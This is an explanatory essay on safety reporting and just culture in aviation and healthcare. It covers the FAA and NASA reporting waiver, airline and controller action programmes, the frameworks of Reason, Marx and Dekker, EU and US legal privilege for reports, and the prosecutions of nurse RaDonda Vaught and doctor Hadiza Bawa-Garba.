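Bond had the better argument about fairness. It is hard to justify letting a pilot off for a violation that others witnessed because someone else reported it. He was much less convincing about whether ending the waiver was worth the risk to the scheme. Burton had asked him for evidence that the waiver was deterring enforcement and how the FAA would protect ASRS from serious damage, and Bond's answers did not satisfy the subcommittee. Bond had also consulted the advisory subcommittee, ignored its views, and acted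 three months before it was due to finish evaluating the scheme. After a hearing on 3 April, Burton invited him back to say, among other things, how much information the FAA expected to lose and how much it was willing to lose. The second hearing never took place, because Bond agreed to delay the change and negotiate.

### What the compromise changed

The waiver remained, but from July 1979 it protected only the person who reported. That person had to prove they had reported, but now had 10 days to do so instead of five. Inspectors now finished their investigation even if they learned of a report, instead of dropping the case, and the FAA could record a violation without imposing a penalty.

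The compromise also excluded people with an earlier violation. At first this meant any violation since the FAA's programme began in 1975, so one mistake could disqualify a pilot indefinitely. Now only violations in the previous five years count. In return for the narrower waiver, the FAA gave reporters firmer protection for what they wrote by putting the use restriction into its regulations, as section 91.57, the predecessor of 91.25.

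This was probably better for learning than the 1976 rule or Bond's plan, because the FAA now waived a person's penalty only in exchange for their own account of the incident.

Reporting did not decline in the long run. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by the time of the change and, by Reynard's count, approximately 297,000 by the scheme's nineteenth year. That is roughly 17,500 a year after 1979, more than three times the earlier rate. The average could conceal a fall in 1980, and growth in air traffic and multiple reports of the same event must account for some of the increase. But the figures show that the scheme could grow without protecting everyone involved in an event.

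### Aviation Safety Action Programs

The FAA's waiver does not bind an airline. The captain who climbed through 11,000 feet may keep her certificate and still face discipline from her employer, who can learn of the deviation from the controller or from the aircraft's own data.

Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) spread through American airlines from the 1990s. An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement covering one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. The employee reports to the airline. A committee with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report and how to respond to it. The members try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, the FAA's member decides.

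Some reports are the only reason the FAA knows about an event. The agency calls these sole-source reports, and if the committee accepts one, the FAA takes no enforcement action. The captain's report would not be sole-source because radar also recorded her deviation. Under the FAA's 2002 terms for these programmes, she could receive a warning notice or a letter of correction, but not a fine or a suspension. The committee can also require employees to take more training, and those who do not complete it can lose the protection.

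The company agrees not to use an accepted report to start or support disciplinary action. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. Even if the committee rejects her report, the captain may qualify for the waiver, provided the airline forwards a copy to NASA within 10 days.

An ASAP offers reporters less secrecy than ASRS so that it can do more with their reports. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing sign, but it does not tell an airline which of its pilots needs retraining, whereas an ASAP committee can arrange that training. The reporter has to trust the employer and the regulator, both of which can punish, and the union member is on the committee partly to make that trust reasonable.

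The pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed in October 2008 when the company and the Allied Pilots Association failed to agree on how far it should protect pilots from company discipline. The FAA had not withdrawn its own promise to pilots, but that promise was not enough to keep the programme going without an agreement between the pilots and their employer.

### The controllers' version

The FAA both employs and regulates controllers. Their programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, began in 2008 and uses a similar committee, with members from air traffic management, the controllers' union and the FAA office that oversees air traffic safety. The programme's agreement, rather than the NASA waiver, protects controllers from penalties.

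The FAA's count of reported separation losses, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 1,895 in the year to September 2011 to 4,394 the following year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA said that this was probably due to its new way of collecting reports, which relied on people who no longer feared punishment and, at some facilities, on automatic detection. Congress's audit office and the Transportation Department's inspector general were not fully convinced, because error rates had also risen at centres with computerised reporting. Controllers' willingness to report errors should make less difference where a computer records them anyway, so some of the increase may have been real.

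## Just culture: deciding which conduct is still punished

Both the FAA's waiver and the ASAP agreements exclude certain intentional conduct, but their wording leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it. A mechanic who skips an inspection step because the manual describes the wrong part acts deliberately, and so does one who skips it to get home early. Most people would want to punish only the mechanic who was in a hurry. Just culture is an attempt to settle in advance how an organisation will distinguish such cases, so that people can judge before they report whether they are likely to be punished.

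### Why neither blame nor amnesty will do

The psychologist James Reason (1997) set out the best-known version of just culture in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. He criticises a 1978 ruling, Alidair v Taylor, in which the English judge Lord Denning held that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard justifies dismissal. Everybody makes mistakes, so an employer applying this rule consistently would eventually dismiss every pilot and control-room operator. Punishment also tends to come long after the act. According to Reason's summary of the psychology, delayed punishment generally does not improve behaviour, and it causes resentment even among people who only face the prospect of being punished.

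Reason also rejects a blanket amnesty. Front-line staff usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and they lose respect for a disciplinary system that never punishes those who do. They are also the people a reckless colleague is most likely to injure. Reason bases these points, and his estimate that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, on fairness and experience more than on data. If the estimate is roughly right, an organisation can keep its power to punish and still promise most reporters that they will not be punished.

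In the 1990s, British Airways had a rule that it would consider disciplining someone over a reported incident only if they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken.

### Reason's decision tree

Reason's decision tree is for use after an accident or a serious near miss. For each unsafe act, the investigator works through up to five questions.

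1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, the act is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the criminal law. In every other case the investigator goes on.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, the act is highly culpable, though less so if the person was treating a medical condition.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure? If so, the investigator asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure is a possible reckless violation. Breaking a bad one is a system-induced violation, where the problem lies more with the organisation than with the individual.
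4. Would a well-motivated person with comparable skills and experience have been likely to do the same thing in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, the investigator looks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience. Where these explain the act, it is a largely blameless system-induced error. Otherwise it is a possible negligent error.
5. If the person passes the substitution test, do they have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but someone with such a history may need training, counselling or a different job.

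Reason illustrates the medical exception with a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard a clearance to 7,500 feet as 5,000 and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The aircraft came out of cloud a little over 200 feet above the ground, and the captain acted just in time. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason thinks this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

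Neil Johnston, another writer on aviation safety, proposed the substitution test. Reason suggests putting it to a "jury" of the person's peers, who must ask themselves whether they could be sure they would not have done the same. This should reduce the effect of hindsight, because the peers have to picture events as they looked at the time. People who fail the test are not always blamed. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would have failed it, since competent technicians did not work as he did. But he was largely self-taught, nobody had supervised him properly, and the inquiry found him hardworking and highly motivated.

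The tree does not settle every case. Reason would impose severe sanctions for sabotage and for dangerous use of drink or drugs without a medical reason, but he puts possible recklessness and possible negligence in a grey area that calls for careful judgement. Many disputed cases fall into these two categories. Organisations have still copied the tree widely. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, uses nearly the same questions in its *Decision making chart*.

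### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aircraft maintenance errors, adapted the doctrine for hospitals. In his 2001 primer, Marx, in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, distinguished human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. By the time of an interview published as PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had reduced these to three categories:

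- Human error is inadvertent, such as drifting over the speed limit without noticing.
- At-risk behaviour is a choice that raises risk where the person does not see the risk or believes it justified. A nurse might skip an identity check because she thinks she knows the patient.
- Reckless behaviour is a choice to put other people in harm's way, such as driving drunk.

Managers are supposed to console people after a human error, coach them after at-risk behaviour and punish recklessness. A flow chart from the University of Maryland Medical System (UMMS, 2020) combines these responses with questions adapted from Reason's tree. Managers who use the chart must also look for a system failure in all three cases, so that they don't console or coach someone instead of fixing the equipment.

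The three-category version has no separate category for knowing violations. Marx told PSNet that violating a policy is sometimes the right thing to do, because no rule fits every circumstance. His categories have kept changing, and Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) describes a 2019 version with five.

Marx says that hospital staff name at-risk behaviour as the biggest contributor to harm, while Reason estimates that about nine in ten unsafe acts are blameless. Neither man would punish most of this conduct, but they disagree about whether to call it a choice.

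### One nurse under both schemes

Suppose a nurse needs a sedative for a patient. Her ward keeps its drugs in a computer-controlled cabinet, which normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has approved it for that patient. Hospital policy lets nurses override the cabinet in an emergency. This is not an emergency, but approvals often come an hour late, and her colleagues override the cabinet every day. She dismisses the warning on the screen, accidentally picks a drug with a similar name and gives it to the patient, who stops breathing and spends two days in intensive care. (The case resembles that of RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse whom prosecutors charged after a patient died.)

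Under Reason's tree, the override and the choice of drug are separate acts. She was sober, and she meant to override the cabinet but did not mean to hurt anyone. She knew she was breaking the policy, but nobody could follow it and sedate patients on time, so the override is a system-induced violation. Picking the wrong drug was a slip. Reason considers a slip more culpable if the person was knowingly breaking a procedure at the time, so the verdict on the slip also depends on whether the policy was workable.

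Under Marx's scheme, her manager would console her over the slip. She chose to override and thought it was justified, which makes the override at-risk behaviour, so the manager would coach her and try to speed up the approvals. *Just culture*, published by the CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal cases, gives ignoring alerts in an electronic medical record as an example of at-risk behaviour and recommends coaching.

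The table changes one fact at a time and gives the verdict on the override.

| Changed fact | Reason's tree | Marx's categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | System-induced violation | At-risk: coach |
| The patient comes to no harm | System-induced violation | At-risk: coach |
| Approvals arrive within minutes | Possible reckless violation | At-risk if she saw no real danger: coach |
| No colleague overrides the cabinet | System-induced violation, if the policy is still unworkable | At-risk or reckless, depending on what she knew |

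The two schemes disagree when approvals arrive quickly. Reason asks whether the rule was workable, whereas Marx asks how the nurse saw the risk. If the rule was workable, an investigator using Reason's tree arrives at possible recklessness before reaching the substitution test, even though any of the nurse's colleagues would have acted as she did.

Reason accepts, however, that breaking a rule can become so automatic that it no longer involves a conscious decision. If the nurse dismissed the warning out of habit, an investigator might decide that she did not "knowingly" violate the policy, go on to the substitution test and find her blameless. Two managers could therefore agree on all the facts, use the same tree and still reach different verdicts because they understood "knowingly" differently.

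One fact in the table can also be evidence about another. If every other nurse waits for the pharmacist and still sedates patients on time, the policy was probably workable. If her manager had already coached her about overrides, it would be harder for her to claim that she had not seen the danger.

Marx's answer seems better for a routine override, because punishing one nurse for a habit of the whole ward would probably leave the habit in place. Its weakness is that the more common a dangerous practice becomes, the less likely anyone is to be held accountable for it. Marx accepts that this happens and gives the example of doctors on their rounds, who he says clean their hands as required only about half the time. He says outsiders would see this as reckless, but hospitals tolerate it.

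### Why harm should not decide the penalty

In the second row of the table, both verdicts would be the same without the harm. In practice, harm often changes the verdict because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the person making it could not have known what that would be. Marx describes hospitals that look for the last person to touch an injured patient but ignore the same behaviour when nobody gets hurt, an attitude he calls "no harm, no foul".

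Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurses on a ward override the cabinet 50 times a day. One override in 5,000 leads to a wrong drug, and one wrong drug in ten does serious harm. An override then causes serious harm about once every 2.7 years. If the manager punishes only harmful overrides, the nurse is punished for something her colleagues do every day. The others have little reason to change, because the odds of punishment are tiny. The manager also has no occasion to deal with the habit until it injures someone.

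Harm does determine what explanation, treatment and compensation the hospital owes the patient. Marx holds the organisation accountable for that, and individuals accountable for the risks they choose to take. Many people would still find it hard to accept that a nurse whose patient nearly died should get the same coaching as one whose patient was unharmed. That reaction isn't limited to hospitals, since the criminal law often punishes a dangerous driver more severely if somebody dies.

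Judging conduct alone can also discourage reporting. A nurse who reports a near miss has little to fear under "no harm, no foul", but under Marx's rule a reckless near miss deserves the same punishment as a reckless injury, so reporting one may expose her to discipline. A hospital that adopts his rule therefore has more need to keep reports confidential or restrict their use.

Harm can also influence which cases anyone examines. Under *Tough safety calls*, guidance from the Utah hospital system U of U Health, staff classify a report as a patient safety event only if a departure from accepted practice reached the patient and caused harm. The investigation that follows may include a substitution test. An override that caused no harm would not count, however dangerous it was. Reason's tree has a milder form of the same problem, because investigators use it only after an accident or a serious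 near miss.

### Gross negligence in European and international law

The European Union's 2014 regulation on occurrence reporting defines a just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions and decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The phrase about experience and training is in effect a rough substitution test.

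The regulation protects the reporter and anyone else the report mentions. Subject to national criminal law, a government may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from a report. Authorities may not use the report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, and employers may not penalise them based on what the reporter supplied.

People lose these protections for wilful misconduct. They also lose them for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if the conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. This is much more specific than the equivalent rule in *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which simply excluded "gross negligence". The wording suggests a high threshold. But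 foreseeable damage is enough to meet the last condition, while a near miss meets it only if it seriously compromised safety, so harm still has some influence on who loses protection.

The FAA's use restriction can cover even a deliberate violation, whereas a European pilot whose conduct was questionable has to guess, before reporting it, how someone else will classify it. But European pilots have legal protection against their employers, which American pilots usually get only through an agreement such as an ASAP.

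The employer usually makes the first decision about whether conduct was grossly negligent. Each organisation must write its own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives. A national body may ask to review those rules before they take effect, and employees can complain to it without penalty. The UK has kept the same exception. Its version of the article, *Protection of the information source*, allows the Civil Aviation Authority to ask to see the rules.

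A court may make a separate decision, because the regulation does not override national criminal law. A prosecutor could charge a pilot even if the airline found that he had made an honest mistake. The regulation is meant to reduce this risk by requiring aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the need for continued safety reporting. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) acknowledged difficulties in applying the just-culture provisions.

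The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sets worldwide standards on safety management in Annex 19 to its founding convention. These standards let a national authority lift the protection of safety information when the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime, as defined in national law. Information about the same act could therefore be protected in one country but not in another. ICAO (2025) adopted an amendment to the annex in June 2025, which becomes applicable on 26 November 2026.

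### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Brisbane and a former airline pilot, argues that the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is one that people draw. In his view, an investigator can't detect recklessness in an action the way a blood test detects alcohol. Someone judges the action reckless afterwards, knowing how things ended and often with a stake in the judgment. Better definitions won't solve this problem, so the most important question is who has the authority to draw the line.

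The nurse's manager may be responsible for the late approvals and would benefit if the nurse were found reckless. A colleague who overrides the cabinet every day has the opposite interest. A prosecutor may know little about how wards work.

Dekker also objects to these schemes' focus on individuals. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, he rejects what he calls the Old View, in which people are the main threat to otherwise safe systems. A flow chart that sorts people by culpability can preserve that view, even if most of them are classed as blameless.

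Marx's own account partly supports Dekker. He told PSNet that the local culture ultimately decides what is reckless, and that nobody can simply proclaim it. His example is the time-out, a pause before surgery in which the team confirms that it has the right patient and procedure. A hospital can make skipping the time-out reckless by declaring it so and enforcing the rule. If the hospital stops enforcing the rule, skipping the time-out becomes at-risk behaviour again. Marx also found that hospital staff judged the same hand-hygiene lapse very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had committed it.

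Dekker's alternative is restorative just culture, which he developed in 2014. Its starting questions are who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. The patient might need an honest explanation and an apology, and the nurse might need support and a chance to help put things right. The hospital would have to fix the delays that led to the override. People still have to account for what they did, but the aim is to repair harm and restore trust rather than match a penalty to an offence. Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in Liverpool, was the first to try this on a large scale.

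Defenders of the conventional doctrine can accept that people draw the line between acceptable and punishable conduct and still think some lines are better than others. Legislators choose speed limits, but drivers can know the limit before they set off. Employers can similarly publish their rules, let peers judge difficult cases and allow appeals. Reason's jury of peers and the EU's requirement to consult staff both take some of the power to draw the line away from managers.

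A restorative process probably also needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. If a surgeon operates while drunk, the hospital has to stop him before it discusses anyone's needs. Dekker could call this protection instead of punishment, but somebody must still decide that the surgeon is too dangerous to work. Somebody must also decide who counts as hurt and whether an apology is enough, and a powerful manager could distort those decisions too.

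Dekker's objection is strongest for cases in the middle of the scale. Few people would dispute that drunken surgery is unacceptable or that misreading a label can be an honest mistake. The nurse's override is much less clear, and whether she gets coaching or a suspension may depend on who judges the case.

### Do people reach the same verdict?

*Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people in Spain use the three categories. The researchers made seven short comic-style films based on real incidents and recruited 449 viewers, of whom 318 were healthcare professionals, including managers, and the rest were patient representatives, journalists and other public figures. Each viewer watched two films and, before any discussion, classified the characters' conduct as honest error, at-risk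 behaviour or reckless behaviour. The researchers compared these answers with a classification they had agreed beforehand.

The answers matched the researchers' classification in 48.4 percent of the 2,610 usable judgements. Random guessing among the three categories would match in about a third. Agreement was 67.4 percent for conduct the researchers considered reckless, 48.3 percent for honest error and 46.0 percent for at-risk behaviour.

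These percentages imply that the researchers considered the conduct reckless in at most about 12 percent of the judgements, but viewers chose "reckless" in 25.9 percent. More than two-thirds of the viewers' reckless verdicts must therefore have been about conduct that the researchers had put in a milder category. In a real hospital, the people judged this way would face punishment when the reference answer was consolation or coaching. Managers chose "reckless" slightly less often, in 23.0 percent of their judgements, though the groups did not all watch the same films.

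In one film, which is close to the nurse's case, a nursing assistant prepares a medicine incorrectly and the wrong resident receives it. Most viewers (55.9 percent) classed the preparation as an honest error, but 72.9 percent classed giving the medicine to the wrong resident as at-risk behaviour, and their explanations emphasised the checks that staff had skipped. They judged the two acts separately, as Reason recommends.

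Managers would probably disagree less in everyday use than the study suggests. The researchers chose incidents near the boundaries between categories, excluded people who had served on just-culture committees, and gave viewers written definitions but no decision tree. The reference classification was also the researchers' own, so a viewer who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. On the other hand, none of the films ended in a death, because the researchers feared that fatal outcomes would distort people's judgements. A real death could distort a manager's judgement in the same way.

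Managers could agree with each other and still reach verdicts that their staff consider unfair. *Changing the Way We Respond to Errors Improves Patient Safety*, from the New York health system Mount Sinai, acknowledges that managers often lack the training to apply just culture consistently and that most front-line staff don't know what it means for them. Mount Sinai was introducing a training programme with Marx at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the need for one. But the doctor-and-nurse comparison points to the same problem, because a nurse who sees a doctor escape discipline for the same lapse is unlikely to consider the flow chart fair.

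Researchers can measure these perceptions with the Just Culture Assessment Tool, a 27-item questionnaire that includes the statement "I trust that the hospital will handle events fairly". In *From blame to learning*, a study of a training programme for head nurses, the head nurses filled it in. A high score from them would show that supervisors trust the system, but the staff nurses who report to them may trust it less.

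## Healthcare: protecting reports from courts, regulators and employers

A hospital that adopts just culture can make promises only on behalf of its own managers. If the nurse who overrode the drug cabinet reports her mistake, her manager may coach her, as Marx recommends. But the patient can still sue, the state licensing board can suspend her, and a prosecutor can charge her. Her report would be useful to all of them.

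A nurse who reports an error has more people to fear than a pilot who reports a near miss to NASA. The pilot mainly has to fear the FAA and his airline. NASA's scheme, ASRS, excludes accidents, but a hospital scheme can't sensibly do the same, because hospitals most need to understand the events that injure patients. Many hospital reports therefore concern a patient who may have a good claim to compensation. The nurse also usually files her report in a system that her employer runs, and the employer needs to know who was involved so that it can treat the patient and retrain staff.

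### The 2005 Act

American law deals with part of this problem through legal privilege, which keeps safety reports out of court proceedings or disciplinary files. Congress created a national privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The government's rules under the Act, published in the Federal Register as *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), describe a voluntary programme in which hospitals and other providers share information about safety events with patient safety organisations.

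These organisations can be public or private. Each must certify that its main activity is improving the safety and quality of care, and have contracts with more than one provider in every two-year period. Health insurers cannot take part. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the organisations and enforces confidentiality. Each hospital therefore chooses which organisation to report to, rather than all hospitals reporting to a single recipient like NASA.

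The Act protects "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code's *Title 42, § 299b–21* defines this to include reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it, if they could improve care. It also includes deliberations within the provider's own process for collecting and analysing such information. It does not include the patient's medical record, or anything that the provider collects or keeps separately from that process. Sending a copy of such a record to a patient safety organisation does not make the record protected. The patient's lawyer can therefore see the chart entry showing which drug the nurse gave, but probably not her colleagues' later analysis of why she picked it.

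The privilege in *Title 42, § 299b–22* of the U.S. Code prevents anyone from obtaining work product by subpoena, freedom-of-information request or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Courts and state licensing bodies generally cannot admit it as evidence either. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a provider, patient or reporter faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act.

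The protection has several exceptions. A prosecutor can use work product in a criminal case if a judge first reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case, and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Work product can also be disclosed if every provider it identifies agrees, or if an employee needs it to prove retaliation. A hospital may share it with researchers, its accrediting body or the Food and Drug Administration, and it generally stays privileged.

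The criminal exception matters more in healthcare than it would in aviation. A pilot's honest mistake is rarely a crime if nobody gets hurt, whereas a prosecutor may treat a nurse's fatal mistake as homicide. The exception could then apply to reports that the Act is meant to encourage.

The Act does least to protect staff from their employers. A hospital may not dismiss someone, deny them promotion or give them a bad evaluation because they reported in good faith, and an employee can sue for reinstatement and back pay. But these protections cover the reporting, not the conduct reported. HHS's rules let a provider use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. The Act would allow a hospital to read the nurse's account, dismiss her for the error in it, and refuse to show it to the patient. Under an ASAP agreement, an airline could not use an accepted report in this way.

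### Where courts have drawn the line

Marietta Jones fell on her way to the bathroom in a Kentucky hospital in May 2022. A caregiver was with her, but her illness had left her confused and she could not remember the fall. Staff found the next day that she had broken her hip. Her medical record did not show where or how she had fallen. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of what had gone wrong and how to prevent it. When she sued, the hospital refused to hand over either document.

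The Supreme Court of Kentucky, in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), held that the Act protected the whole analysis, including the factual parts, but not the incident report. State rules required hospitals to track incidents, and this hospital's policy required nursing staff to complete the report before the end of the shift, so the hospital would have had to create it even without the Act. Kentucky's separate privilege for reviews of professional conduct did not apply either, because the report described an event without evaluating anyone.

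This was a reasonable result for Jones, who needed to find out what had happened to her, but it was less good for reporting. The Act gave less protection to the person who first described the fall than to the people who later studied it, yet a form that someone fills in before going home is more likely to contain a frank admission than an analysis that managers review later.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by keeping two sets of records, one for safety analysis and one for state regulators. The Eleventh Circuit approved this arrangement in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). Tara Loux, a surgeon whose employer had dismissed her after surgical errors, claimed discrimination and wanted files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. A trial judge ordered the hospital to produce them because it had used them for purposes besides reporting to a patient safety organisation. The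 appeals court held that the Act contains no "sole purpose" requirement. The judge then reconsidered and refused her the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

Florida's highest court had earlier taken a much narrower view of the privilege. In 2004 the state's voters adopted Amendment 7, which gives patients a right to see records of any "adverse medical incident". This includes incidents involving other patients and acts that could have caused injury but did not (Justia, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*, 2017). A hospital in Jacksonville argued that the federal Act overrode this right. The Supreme Court of Florida disagreed in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), holding that a hospital could not shield such records by choosing where to file them. The US Supreme Court declined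 to hear the hospital's appeal.

That did not resolve the question, even in Florida. In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, a later case about injuries at a birth, Florida's First District Court of Appeal held that the federal Act did override Amendment 7 for a hospital's safety event report. The parties settled while the case was before the state's Supreme Court. Courts elsewhere also differ. A 2025 ruling in Pennsylvania, described in the National Law Review, held that a hospital's internal deliberations can be privileged even if it never sends them to a patient safety organisation. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) reports that, in the state's first appellate decision on the Act, the court ordered a hospital to disclose the documents it was trying to protect.

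These disputes make it hard to tell staff in advance what protection they will have. If a nurse knows only that privilege depends on the state, the form and the hospital's filing system, she may reasonably assume that her report isn't privileged.

### England's system

England has no equivalent privilege for ordinary incident reports. Staff of the National Health Service (NHS) usually record an incident in their own organisation's system, which passes it to a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. This replaced the National Reporting and Learning System, which began in 2003 as a voluntary scheme. A narrower protection covers evidence given to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates selected national problems. The body generally cannot disclose that evidence without a High Court order.

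The table shows who can normally use a report about an error that injured a patient.

| Who wants the report | US, privileged work product | US, report that state rules require | England, ordinary incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's lawyer | No | Usually, unless a state privilege applies | Usually, if a court orders it |
| Licensing body | No | Usually | Yes, it can demand it |
| Prosecutor | Only if a judge finds that the criminal exception applies | Usually | Usually, with a court order |
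| Employer | Yes, including for discipline | Yes | Yes |

England relies more on how hospitals respond to reports. Under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which the NHS published in August 2022, each organisation plans which incidents it will investigate in depth, based largely on what it expects to learn. Some deaths still require a full investigation, but a team discussion may be enough for many other events. These responses are not supposed to determine blame, liability or the cause of death, which the NHS leaves to employers, courts and coroners.

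The framework replaced one that the NHS had last revised in 2015, when critics were already complaining that health services "collect too much and do too little" with incident reports. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how English services had handled incidents before the change, and blame came up repeatedly. In focus groups at a mental health trust, many staff believed that incident reports were mainly meant to find out how mistakes had happened so that someone could be blamed. Ambulance staff said that they had once feared blame too, but that the fear had eased and they now largely felt supported.

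Punishment may have been rarer than staff feared. There was no disciplinary action in the records of 133 radiation incidents at one trust, and managers typically responded with support and more training. The records cover only one kind of incident at one trust, and might not include discipline that took place elsewhere. But even unfounded fear can deter hospital staff from reporting, as easily as it deters pilots.

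The review also found little evidence that reports led to much learning. In one survey, only 28 percent of staff who had reported an incident had received feedback on what was done about it, and 60 percent had since noticed similar incidents. In another study, 22 root cause analyses produced an average of 3.5 recommended actions each, but only 30 percent of these actions were aimed at the system. Most of the 19 studies were small or covered only a few organisations. They describe the old arrangements, so they provide a baseline for the new framework but cannot show whether it works better.

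### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. The order used the brand name, Versed, but the drug cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, so Vaught found nothing when she typed "VE". She used the override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. She looked at the back of the vial and saw that she had to mix the drug with liquid, but did not check the name on the front. Murphey's heart stopped after the injection, and she died the next day.

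Vaught admitted several errors and told other staff that she had given vecuronium. The hospital dismissed her in January 2018. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It also reached a settlement that prevents the family from disclosing details of the death. Federal inspectors investigated only after an anonymous tip in late 2018.

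Tennessee's nursing board at first decided to take no action. After prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019, the board reopened her case, and in July 2021 it revoked her licence and fined her $3,000. At her trial in March 2022, prosecutors treated the override as evidence of recklessness. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day, and that the hospital had told them to do so when a computer upgrade caused delays. An investigator from the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation testified that the hospital bore heavy responsibility for the death, though the bureau had pursued only the nurse.

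The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The jurors therefore convicted her for conduct that they did not find reckless, whereas Marx would punish only reckless conduct. It is less clear whether she would be culpable under Reason's tree, because a nurse who fails to read the name on a vial might fail the substitution test.

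Prosecutors charged Vaught over Murphey's death, not for reporting her mistakes, but her admissions made the case easier to prosecute. The American Nurses Association was therefore only partly right to describe the verdict as "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". Privilege would probably not have helped Vaught much, because she also described her mistakes to state investigators and the nursing board, outside any safety review.

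The difference between her treatment and her employer's is more damaging to reporting. Vaught admitted her mistake and lost her job, her licence and her criminal case, while the hospital hid the cause of death from the authorities and faced no criminal charge. Other nurses could reasonably conclude that it is safer to stay silent about a mistake.

### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, was responsible for his care for much of that day. She first thought he had a stomach infection, took hours to look at an X-ray that showed pneumonia, and did not make it clear that his usual heart medicine should be withheld. But she was also covering for an absent colleague, and a computer failure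 delayed blood results. The supervising consultant was away from the hospital until late afternoon, and when she told him about the results, he did not examine Jack.

In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence. The jury also convicted a nurse, Isabel Amaro. A professional tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year in 2017. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, considered this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

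By then many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections to convict her. British doctors write these notes about difficult cases as part of their training and appraisal, and a frank one can read much like an incident report. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said that her electronic portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury and that the court had considered reflections written after the event irrelevant to the facts. According to some accounts, the prosecution did receive a form about the case with her consultant's statement, but he had filled it in himself after talking to her, and she reportedly never signed it.

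The record therefore does not support the claim that her own reflections led to her conviction. Doctors still had reason to worry, because no law prevented a court from ordering them to disclose their reflective notes. In 2018, a government review led by the surgeon Norman Williams recommended removing the GMC's power to demand reflective material from doctors under investigation. The GMC said it did not ask for such notes anyway. Neither the proposed change nor the GMC's stated practice would prevent a criminal court from obtaining them.

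### Did reporting fall?

After the Vaught verdict, the American Hospital Association predicted a "chilling effect", and nursing organisations warned that staff would hide mistakes. After the High Court struck off Bawa-Garba, some British doctors said they would stop writing honest reflections. These were predictions and statements of intent, made before anyone could have measured a change in reporting.

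The available figures provide little evidence. The number of reports made each year to England's national system kept rising after 2015, which counts against a general collapse in reporting. But nurses file far more of these reports than doctors do, so the total could have risen even if doctors reported less. It could also have risen if staff continued to record falls and missing equipment but kept quiet about their own drug errors. In a study published in 2022, ambulance staff told researchers that blame had eased, but they were not the group most likely to identify with Bawa-Garba.

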